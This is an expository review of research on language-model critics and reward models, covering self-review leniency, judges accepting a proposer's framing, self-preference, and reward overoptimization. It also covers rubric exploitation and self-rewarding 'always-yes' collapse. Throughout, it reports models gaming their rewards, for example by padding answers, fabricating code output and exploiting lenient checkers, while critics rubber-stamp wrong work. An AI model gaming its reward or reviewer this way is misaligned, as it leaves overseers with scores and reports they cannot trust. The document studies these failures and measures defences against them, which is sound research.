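Telling the model who wrote the patch had little effect. In a fresh conversation, average ratings stayed within about half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The bias came from where the patch appeared in the conversation, and in the coding tests it was strongest when the model had actually written the patch. For patches by another model, AUROC was 0.99 even in the two formats that had caused problems.

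Tests on fixed examples can miss this problem. A team usually tests its critic on stored patches with known outcomes, written by people or other models. The critic separates good patches from bad ones almost perfectly, and the team sets its approval threshold based on that result. In production, the same critic judges patches it has just written and is less able to tell which are wrong, so more wrong patches pass than the test predicted. To detect this, the team has to test the critic on its own new output, in the same conversation format as the real pipeline.

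Copying the work into a new conversation and asking for the review there is an easy fix, at least in these experiments. It takes somewhat more computation, because the system can't reuse what it has already computed for the original conversation. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is still unknown.

An earlier experiment found a similar pattern in error correction. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, took 14 open models without extended reasoning and placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own partly written answer. The measure was

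blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's answer / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

The average blind spot was 64.5%. At that rate, a model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message would recover from only about 28 in its own answer. Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, because the errors are the same in both cases.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. Training one model on about 5,300 examples that included self-corrections reduced it by 76%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to ordinary training data, which rarely shows a model correcting itself. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot.

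Khullar and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from more reasoning. The results may differ because the two experiments measured different things. Tsui tested whether a model could recover from mistakes while still writing its answer, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating of finished work. A model that tends to catch mistakes as it writes may not judge finished work more strictly.

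The 64.5% figure applies to planted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. They knew enough to catch at least that share. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or because of some other failure, but attributing the errors to the user wasn't enough to overcome it. On these math and factual questions, a fresh conversation would have left most of the errors in place.

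### Accepting the generator's framing

A critic in a fresh conversation still reads what the generator wrote, including its account of the problem. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed an answer and argued for it. The same model then acted as critic and agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the result. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid.

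Depending on the model, the critics approved 22–53% of wrong answers and rejected 1–16% of correct ones. In 85–100% of the wrongful approvals reviewed, the critic accepted the proposer's framing. For example, it checked whether the answer followed the proposer's rule, but not whether the rule fit the puzzle.

Judges made the same mistake. In one puzzle, the proposer described the output as four copies of the input, two of them flipped. A judge given only this explanation checked the grid against it row by row and approved it, although 165 cells were wrong. Testing the rule on one of the puzzle's examples would have exposed the error.

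The 85–100% figure is weak evidence about the cause. A single language model labeled the transcripts, and no human checked its labels. A critic that couldn't find the right rule would also appear to accept the proposer's rule. Because the same model played both roles, the critic may have failed in some of these cases because it had the same gaps as the proposer.

A comparison within the same study gives better evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 judged puzzle answers both with and without the proposer's argument for them.

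| What the judge saw | Wrong answer approved | Correct answer rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16% of puzzles | 21% of puzzles |
| Answer and argument | 28% of puzzles | 2.5% of puzzles |

Showing the judge the argument reduced the total number of errors, but most of the remaining errors were now false acceptances. Based on these numbers, showing the argument is worthwhile only if a false acceptance is less than about 1.6 times as harmful as a false rejection. A team that mainly wants to keep bad patches out might therefore do better to hide the agent's summary from the reviewer.

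A critic can also help by starting from the problem instead of the proposed solution. One programming task asked for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The submitted program set the lower limit for that total at *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. A judge working alone traced the sample inputs and approved the program. When a critic derived the correct minimum from the problem statement, the judge built a new test case and rejected the program. Elasky and colleagues suggest that judges should explicitly compare the proposer's framing with the critic's before deciding, but they have not tested this.

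### The disputed preference for familiar text

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others. Khullar and colleagues cite 2024 work that traces it to familiarity. Models gave higher scores to text they found more predictable, and a model's own output is usually predictable to it. A model could also score text from related models higher for the same reason.

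Recent studies disagree about how often judges favor answers from themselves or related models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge in its main test on medical questions ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. The judges favored answers from related models by about as much. Telling judges which model had written each answer reduced the effect by about 8%, so hiding the names would do little to help. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' preferences with human preferences in seven languages and found that judges favored their own model family in nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model.

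By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that apparent self-preference disappeared once it controlled for other differences. In the uncontrolled scores, GPT-5.5 gave its own texts an average of 5.78 and other models' texts 4.92, while Grok 4.3 gave its own 3.68 and others' 4.35. Three of the ten judges scored their own texts significantly higher in these scores, and two scored them significantly lower.

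Some of the disagreement comes from how studies handle quality. If GPT-5.5 writes better answers than most models, it should score them higher, and a simple comparison would count that as bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* avoids this by comparing different judges on the same answer, but because it measures each judge against other models, it can't detect a bias that all the judges share. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that adjusted for quality and still found family bias.

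A judge that answered a question incorrectly will often prefer its own wrong answer to a correct one simply because the question is too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing this rate with how often the judge prefers a similar model's wrong answer. For example, a judge might pick its own wrong answer over a correct one 60% of the time, and a similar model's wrong answer 55% of the time. Only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference, because the judge would make the other errors regardless of who wrote the answer.

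Those 55 points matter more to a pipeline because self-preference is a difference between two error rates, while the share of wrong outputs that get through depends on the rates themselves. A reviewer that approves 40% of wrong patches from every model has no self-preference but is still a poor reviewer. Finding no self-preference also doesn't rule out leniency toward the critic's own turn, which needs a separate test.

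Critics can also share a standard that differs from people's. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five model judges with three human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. On whether the language was acceptable, the correlation was 0.36 between two judges and between two people, but only 0.21 between a judge and a person. Judges came much closer to people on whether answers met checkable task requirements, where the correlation was 0.42 between a judge and a person and 0.47 between two people. The mismatch on subjective questions remained after controlling for self-preference.

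Reading the critic's explanations may not reveal the problem. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges could give reasons that fully supported their verdicts even when human annotators preferred the other answer.

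## Training a model against a fixed critic

Retrying and selecting don't change the generator, so it keeps producing the same mix of good and bad work. Training makes whatever the critic approves more common. If the critic wrongly approves a rare kind of bad work, training can make that kind so common that most of the critic's verdicts are wrong, even though the critic hasn't changed.

Suppose half of the coding agent's patches are correct, and the reviewer approves 90% of those. Another 49% are ordinary wrong patches, and it approves 10% of those. The remaining 1% are wrong and contain a comment claiming that another module handles permissions, and it approves all of them. At the start, *f* is 12%. Assume each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of patch by the reviewer's approval rate for that kind, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

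| Round | Correct patches | Wrong patches with the comment | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 51% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 90% |
| 10 | 95% | 5% | 91% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% | 91% |
| 40 | 42% | 58% | 96% |
| 60 | 8% | 92% | 99% |

Training works well for the first three rounds because the ordinary wrong patches disappear. After that, nearly every wrong patch has the comment, so *f* is close to 1 while *t* is still 0.9, and each round favors wrong patches over correct ones. The acceptance rate rises throughout. This is called critic capture, in which the critic's score rises during optimization while independently measured quality falls.

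Real training adjusts a model's weights rather than a table of shares, but *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar rule for the GRPO algorithm and compares it to natural selection. Kinds of answer that score above their group's average become more common, and the rest become rarer. A kind of answer that the model never produces can't become more common, however highly the critic would score it.

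### How true quality rises and then falls

Tracking true quality with human raters would require new ratings at every stage of optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by replacing the raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. Finally, they optimized a generator's responses against one fixed proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

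They measured the amount of optimization by how far the generator had moved from its starting point:

*d* = √D_KL(optimized model ‖ starting model)

For best-of-*N* selection, the divergence depends only on the number of candidates and equals log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, using natural logarithms. With the gold score set to zero at the start, the results fitted two formulas:

best-of-*N*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

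reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

α controls the early gains, and β controls how fast they turn into losses. Both values depend on the method and the proxy. Setting the slope of each formula to zero gives the peak. For best-of-*N*, the peak is at *d* = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it is at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), with a gold score of β*d*.

As an illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-*N*.

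| Candidates | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Eight candidates are enough to get 80% of the best possible gain, and by 60,000 a third of that maximum has been lost. If a better critic halved β, the peak score would double, but reaching it would take about 24 million candidates, so few teams would ever use enough to see the score decline.

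For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when *d* ≈ 2.7, and the whole gain is gone by *d* ≈ 7.4. Lowering β to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to *d* ≈ 4.5, so a modest improvement in the critic allows much more optimization before the gold score starts to fall.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*N* formula using data from up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results with 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has a known flaw near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite. Values of *d* also aren't comparable between the two methods. Reinforcement learning moved the generator much further for the same gain, so a team can't assume that a safe distance for one method is safe for the other.

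α and β probably have different causes. Gao and colleagues link α to random error in the proxy's scores, which slows the rise in true quality but never reverses it, as in the bell-curve model described earlier. They attribute most of β to outputs unlike anything in the critic's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the critic may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping.

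Bigger proxies had a smaller β, while a generator with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. Adding a KL penalty to the reward helped no more than stopping early would have, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The result is still a reason not to rely on the penalty to prevent overoptimization, in which training pushes up a critic's score until true quality stalls or falls.

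The experiment used GPT-3 models and could only detect disagreement between the proxy and the gold model, so any mistake they shared counted as quality. Gao and colleagues also thought their generators were too weak to manipulate a critic deliberately, and cautioned that the curves might not hold for models that can. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

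How much optimization a critic can stand depends on how much it learned in the first place. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied the number of comparisons *M* from 600 to 300,000. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

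√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *K* is the KL divergence allowed. The reasoning is that *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, so the critic can do no better than find the best of those, which improves only slowly as their number grows.

Once the data is the limit, doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons, *M*, to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The allowed divergence should grow only in proportion to log *M*. In the experiments, the peak gold score closely followed the predicted curve for the gain, but with the smallest proxy a plain log *M* fitted almost equally well. The slow growth is therefore better established than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues tested only selection and an idealized reweighting of sampled answers, so they have not yet confirmed the result in actual training runs.

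### One training critic, checked by a panel

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern with newer critics and full reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric of weighted criteria, such as naming a particular symptom, and a single critic decided which criteria an answer met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the critic credited. One pair of runs used a weak critic, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

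A reference panel of three critics kept out of training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers on the same rubrics. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92% of both.

The study's main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only what the generator has recently learned to get credit for. At every checkpoint, 25 training steps apart, Mahmoud and colleagues had the model answer the same 300 test questions and then took these steps:

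1. They listed the criteria that the training critic credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint.
2. They marked those that all three panel members rejected.
3. They divided the total weight of the marked criteria by the total weight of the list.

If the critic newly credits criteria worth 200 points and the panel unanimously rejects 78 of those points, the rate is 39%. Under the weak critic, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong critic, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained against the weak critic on medicine, the rate rose in much the same way as it had for the smaller generator.

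The trend in the share of mistakes among newly credited criteria is more informative than its level. Some mistakes will always appear, because an inconsistent critic will sometimes credit a criterion it rejected at the previous checkpoint. The share can also rise because real improvements run out and mistakes make up more of what remains. But the panel's scores show that the weak critic's later rewards mostly didn't reflect real improvement. In medicine, the panel's scores rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and had slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak critic's scores kept rising.

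The panel can also be wrong. In a separate comparison with medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts' verdicts about as well as the panel members did. The panel is useful more because the generator never trained against it than because of its accuracy.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups of similar size:

- In 36% of cases, the critic gave full credit for part of a requirement, such as stating a recommendation without the distinction that the criterion also asked for.
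- In 35%, it credited something that the answer only implied.
- In 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim.

Language models sorted the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain. The weak critic made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types barely differed between critics or changed during training. The generator apparently learned to write answers that drew ordinary lenient grading, and did so more and more often, rather than discovering a secret phrase.

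The damage showed on HealthBench, an outside benchmark that grades medical answers against rubrics written by physicians. With the weak critic, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong critic, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. The model trained with the weak critic still finished above its starting score, so the mistake was to keep training after step 200.

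### A warning sign that needs no panel

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the generator and the rubrics. The generator first answers each question ten times with the rubric in its prompt. The same model then calculates how probable each of those answers would be if it had seen only the question. The gap is

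average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the averages are −1.4 without the rubric and −1.0 with it, the gap is −0.4. The gap moves toward zero as the model learns to do without the rubric what it would do with it. When the gap stops shrinking, then regardless of the critic's scores, training has probably stopped teaching the model to satisfy the rubric.

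In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's scores, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of when they did. Under the weak critics, the gap peaked partway through training and then stalled or reversed. The training critic's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no sign that training should stop earlier. However, each setup had only one training run, and all the generators came from the Qwen2.5 family.

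The gap also can't reveal a problem with the rubric, because it compares the model with a version of itself that follows the same rubric. Under the strong critics, the answers became worse on a broader view of quality, even though the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, which looks like success.

### A better critic does not complete the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the original model with answers from the model trained on medicine under the strong critic. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The same models judged both times, so the reversal came from whether they used the rubrics.

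| Quality, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only about 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the answers nearly tripled in length and made more false claims. Nobody can list every way an answer might mislead or ramble, though it is easy to list what one should include. In the coding example, a checklist that asks for tests, comments and error handling would reward a patch for having more of each, even if that made it harder to maintain.

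Judges working without a rubric were told to mark down long answers with several errors, which may have widened the reversal. The evidence that the rubrics' emphasis caused the decline is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with a more balanced set of rubrics. Compared with the weak critic, a better one cut the loss in overall quality by more than half in medicine and by about four fifths in science. But a critic that applied these rubrics perfectly would still have rewarded the padding.

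### How much critic error can training tolerate?

Some experiments suggest that training can tolerate a great deal of error in the reward. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, using test results as the reward, and corrupted some of those results. In their main experiment, they randomly chose groups of answers to the same problem and reversed every result in each chosen group. With 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within 1 percentage point of the score from training without corruption, and with 30% it was about 2 points lower. The uncertainty is larger than those differences. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

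Much of this tolerance comes from how GRPO calculates updates. Rewards count only relative to the group, so reversing a whole group's results exactly reverses its update. If this happens to 20% of groups, their updates cancel those from another 20%, leaving 60% of the signal on average. The reversals are random, so the model can't learn to cause them. Reversing the results of 10% of individual answers did more harm than reversing whole groups, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864.

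Rad and colleagues give a general version of the argument. Let *w* be the share of wrong answers and *J* = *t* − *f*. In their model of GRPO,

rate of change of *w* = −η · (*J*/σ) · *w*²(1 − *w*)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. Everything except *J* is positive, so *J* alone decides the direction. If the critic approves correct answers more often than wrong ones, wrong answers eventually disappear, and critic errors only slow this down. If *J* is zero the model learns nothing, and if it is negative the model gets worse. Experiments on Python problems showed the predicted switch at *J* = 0.

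Slower learning still lowers final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. According to figures from these experiments compiled by Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended between 14.6% and 16.0% with *J* at 0.3, compared with 20.8% with a clean critic. They also cite a study in which a Qwen model lost only about 4 points when 40% of questions had reversed rewards, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%. The formula predicts at most a delay in both cases.

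The formula gives the direction only at a single moment, because *t* and *f* can change as the model does. In the example that opened this section, *J* started at 0.78, which indicates a good critic, and fell to about −0.1 by round 10 as the same reviewer judged different patches.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced such shifts on purpose by training models on arithmetic problems with an exact checker, to which they added one consistent flaw at a time. One version accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 85.6% without a flaw in the checker, while the "Certainly" flaw held it to 64.3% and the "python" flaw brought it down to 0.6%.

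The two words had different effects because of the text that came with them. The model mostly put "Certainly" in front of ordinary, correct working, but when it used "python", it wrote code and then made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with "conditional advantage", which is how much better or worse than average the answers containing a trigger score on the exact checker. Common triggers with a negative value led to collapse. Triggers with a positive value, common or rare, usually led to a plateau, because the model received full reward whether or not it was right and so had nothing left to learn from.

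Rare triggers with a negative value tended to fade in these experiments, whereas the rare and harmful comment in the opening example took over. The comment spread only because the reviewer rejected a tenth of the correct patches, which made adding the comment a more reliable way to win approval than being right. If the reviewer had approved every correct patch, the wrong patches with the comment would have leveled off at 2%. In the experimental runs with false acceptances, the checker never rejected a correct answer.

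Low initial error rates offered little protection. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close to the right number, *f* rose to nearly 1 by about step 50 and learning stalled. Egashira and colleagues then tried a stricter checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right number. This lowered the initial *f* but gave worse results, probably because the model learned to aim consistently too high or too low. That *f* can rise during training is another reason to measure it on outputs from the current version of the generator (on-policy outputs).

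Consistent false rejections were much less dangerous. A checker that rejected every answer in English delayed training but didn't ruin it. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model padded its answers with repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models could get around the error only by finding another way to be correct, whereas a false acceptance rewards a model for being wrong.

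The two sides of the dispute were therefore mostly studying different errors. Plesner and colleagues state that their random reversals do not represent a critic's persistent blind spots. When they used real models as critics, the results depended heavily on the model. Training with a 30-billion-parameter critic reached a best score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 from clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter critic, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the scores the critic assigned rose. Each comparison rests on a single run.

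Even a persistent error does harm only if the model can find it and exploit it on many problems. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming problems whose weak tests accept the same wrong program every time. Such errors don't average out as random ones do, yet Gupta and Joshi report that they left accuracy on new problems essentially unchanged while inflating the training reward by about 8 points. One plausible reason is that each gap in the tests was specific to one problem, so the model learned nothing reusable by exploiting it. By contrast, some language-model judges have approved empty answers, which a model can give to any question.

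Shared mistakes of the kind described in the previous section seem to fall in between. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong ones. Accuracy dropped by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were, a steady loss rather than a collapse. They conclude overall that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. But the evidence comes from a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

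Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the flawed checker with the exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact checker on one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required it on every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger in nearly every answer but learned to produce correct working as well.

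## Critics that learn together with the model they judge

In the training runs described so far, the critic stayed the same while the generator changed. But one model can play both roles. It writes a patch, reviews the patch under a different prompt, and receives its own approval as the reward. This avoids running a second model and works when no stronger judge is available. However, the reviewer and the generator share the same weights, so every training step changes the reviewer too.

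When a critic learns together with the generator, critic capture can happen in two ways. The generator can learn to produce more of the bad outputs that the critic already approves, which is also how generators overoptimize against a fixed critic. Or training can change the critic so that it starts approving outputs it used to reject.

Suppose 60% of the agent's patches are correct, and the reviewer approves 90% of correct patches (*t* = 0.9) and 30% of incorrect ones (*f* = 0.3). It then approves 66% of all patches. If the agent improves until 70% of its patches are correct, the acceptance rate rises to 72%. If the agent doesn't improve but *f* rises to 0.45, the acceptance rate also rises to 72%, so the reward is the same in both cases.

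### Always-yes collapse

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, trained a small Cohere model, Command R7B, to follow instructions that contain several requirements. Another model had written a checklist for each prompt in advance. Training then repeated these steps:

1. The model writes several responses to a prompt.
2. The same model, now acting as the critic, answers yes or no for each checklist item on each response.
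3. Each response earns a reward based on the share of its items that got a yes. If a prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", a response that meets two of these requirements earns 2/3.
4. GRPO updates the weights using these rewards.

Dash and colleagues measured real quality with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. Over 400 training steps, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% while the reward the model gave itself rose. They attribute this to "always-yes collapse", in which the critic outputs yes for nearly every item on every response. This is an extreme form of rubber-stamping, with *t* and *f* both close to 1. Because GRPO's rewards are relative, the model gets no learning signal once every response receives full marks. That would stall training rather than lower accuracy, so most of the 19-point drop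 probably came earlier, when the critic still scored some responses higher than others but often favored the wrong ones.

Dash and colleagues name two causes. The first, "correlated priors", is the problem of shared gaps described earlier, which may make the critic most overconfident about the responses the generator produces most easily. The second, "gradient coupling", arises because better responses and a more lenient critic both raise the reward, and ordinary training does not favor the better responses.

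A separate run suggests that the second cause mattered a great deal. With a frozen copy of the starting model as the critic, accuracy after 200 steps was 73.8%, so the model neither improved nor collapsed. The frozen copy had the same blind spots as the starting model but couldn't become more lenient. The comparison is imperfect because the run was half as long and because Dash and colleagues reported the best result from several learning rates, which could hide a decline. With two larger outside models as critics, accuracy reached 82.4% and 84.0% after 200 steps. In a separate measurement, those critics accepted 28–29% of unmet requirements, so an outside critic didn't have to be very accurate to be useful.

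To prevent the collapse, Dash and colleagues added three stabilizers to the shared training:

- The model also trains as a critic on labelled examples, where the right verdict for each item is known.
- It trains as a critic on a replay of its own recent responses. The critic votes several times on each item, and the item counts as met if at least 75% of the votes are yes and as unmet if at most 37.5% are. Items in between are left out.
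- A penalty discourages yes-votes on responses that failed at least one item.

| Setup | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.9% |
| Labelled examples, strong penalty, 3 votes | 74.8% |
| Labelled examples, weaker penalty, 3 votes | 75.6% |
| Labelled examples and replay, 3 votes | 76.3% |
| Labelled examples and replay, 8 votes | 77.0% |

The penalty discourages correct yes-votes along with wrong ones. If a response has the required three bullet points and mentions Paris but also uses the banned word "travel", the penalty discourages the correct yes-votes on the first two items too, which may be why the stronger setting did worse. The penalty also applies only to responses that have failed at least one item, so it stops working once the critic passes everything. The replay labels come from the critic's own votes, so only the labelled examples provide information from outside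 the loop.

These runs lasted only 100 steps, while the collapse developed over 400, so they don't show that the stabilizers would keep working in longer training. They also started from the original model, so they tested preventing a collapse rather than repairing one. All the experiments used one model size and one kind of task.

### Separating exploitation from rewriting

When a model judges its own work during training, both routes are possible at once. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) separated them using Scale-RAE, a model that can both create images and answer questions about them. Scale-RAE made an image and then judged whether it matched the prompt. The reward was the strength of its preference for answering "Yes".

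The experiment tested two kinds of critic. One judged whether the image matched the prompt. The other, a control, added noise to the image and scored how well the model could remove it. Each critic was run both on the weights being trained and, separately, on a frozen copy of the original weights. Each of the four combinations had five training runs of 2,000 steps, and everything else about the training was the same.

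For the critic that judged prompt matching, the results were:

| Measure | Frozen critic | Shared critic |
|---|---|---|
| Change on GenEval | −7.6 points | −9.4 points |
| Change on DPG-Bench | −3.0 points | −3.9 points |
| Critic's AUC on a fixed test, before and after | 0.812, 0.812 | 0.812, 0.630 |
| Rise in the critic's score minus change in an outside panel's score | 2.3 standard deviations | 6.2 standard deviations |

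GenEval and DPG-Bench both measure how well images match their prompts. The fixed test contained 300 prompts, each with a good image and a bad one, and AUC is the chance that the critic scored the good one higher. The frozen critic's result stayed the same throughout training because neither its weights nor the test changed. The shared critic got worse in all five runs. It did worst on near misses, where its AUC fell to 0.585, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

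About four fifths of the GenEval loss also occurred with the frozen critic, so exploitation alone can cause most of the loss in quality. Rewriting caused a smaller additional loss but made the critic's score far more misleading, so a team that watched only that score would have thought the worse run was going better.

The training algorithm treated each score as a fixed number and changed the weights only to make high-scoring images more likely. It didn't directly train the critic to give higher scores, but the critic used some of the same weights, so its judgments shifted as a side effect. Chen and Pan point out that such a shift isn't harmful in itself, so they tested whether the critic could still distinguish good images from bad ones.

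With the control critic, the images became less varied, but GenEval scores changed by only 0.2–0.3 points, whether the critic was shared or frozen. The large losses therefore came from optimizing the judgment of prompt matching, not from self-reward in general. The captured models still made varied and coherent images, but with the wrong content. For example, a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and a white truck became a van.

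Three raters also compared images from the original and trained models for 100 prompts, without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, they judged the original model's image the better match for the prompt in 68% of comparisons with the frozen-critic model and 74% with the shared-critic model. They had no clear preference on how well the images were rendered.

### Staleness and self-labelled refresh

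The frozen critic kept its AUC of 0.812 on the fixed test, but it became a poor judge of the images that the generator was now making. Chen and Pan compared its scores on current images with those of a panel of three outside models trained on human preferences. The correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.18 during training. The critic hadn't changed, but the generator had moved toward images that it overrated. (Some of the drop could be statistical, since correlations shrink when scores vary less, but the benchmark losses show that quality really did fall.)

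An obvious response is to retrain the critic on current images. Chen and Pan did this over five rounds of 2,000 steps, refreshing the critic between rounds with labels it had produced itself. Agreement with the panel recovered briefly after each refresh and then fell again, and the peak correlation dropped from 0.50 after the first refresh to 0.19 after the fourth. A likely reason is that self-labelled images show the critic what the generator now makes but not which images are good. If the critic wrongly approves an image, the refresh trains it to approve similar ones.

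*Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used a driving simulator to compare a critic updated on its own labels with one updated on true labels. In each round of the training loop, the critic scored possible routes, the driving model trained on the routes the critic preferred, and the critic was then updated. On a driving score from 0 to 1, the self-labelled critic overstated the first round's improvement by 0.095, compared with 0.045 for the critic with true labels. In all three of its runs, the self-labelled critic also led the system to keep a driving model that was worse than the one it replaced, which never happened with the true-label critic. The true-label critic still overstated improvement partly because gains on the driving scenes used in the loop did not carry over to an unseen city.

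Self-labelled refresh did less harm in simulated robot tasks, where a classifier judged whether each attempt had succeeded. In one run, a refresh contained no failures, and the classifier then missed the failures when the next version of the robot's control model made them. But when Huang and colleagues repeated the 114 decisions with a classifier frozen before training, only 7 changed, and each run still kept the same control model in the end.

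### A locked critic with sparse outside anchors

Chen and Pan's repair deals with the two routes separately. To stop the critic from being rewritten, they let it change along with the generator for the first 250 steps and then locked it. Sharing had widened the gap between the critic's scores and the panel's, and locking removed 89% of that increase. The panel's scores still fell about as much as they did with a critic frozen from the start, because the generator could still exploit the locked critic.

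To limit exploitation, the system uses sparse outside anchors, which are independent scores for a small share of the outputs. The panel scores one image in sixteen, and its score replaces the critic's. In the full version, the system keeps comparing the locked critic with the one that is still changing. When the two drift apart, which happens on about a quarter of steps, the system sends the panel three of the twelve images made for that prompt, choosing those that the changing critic rates highest relative to the locked one. It then uses the panel's scores to correct the critic's scores for the other nine.

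| Source of reward | GenEval score | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.495 | – |
| Locked critic alone | 0.449 | 2.5 |
| Locked critic, simple anchors on 1/16 of images | 0.544 | 2.6 |
| Locked critic, full method on 1/16 of images | 0.602 | 2.9 |
| Panel on every image | 0.515 | 7.4 |
| Separate vision model on every image | 0.560 | 10.4 |

With simple anchors, the model nearly matched the result of having a separate vision model judge every image, in about a quarter of the time. The full method outperformed both, but much of its gain over simple anchors came from a separate change, in which the critic also scored noisier versions of each image. Its lead therefore doesn't show that fewer outside scores are better.

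Using the panel on every image gave a worse result than using it on one in sixteen. The panel's own scores rose much more when it judged every image, but the benchmark scores didn't rise to match. The panel's critics are also learned, and a generator that trains only on their scores can overoptimize them too.

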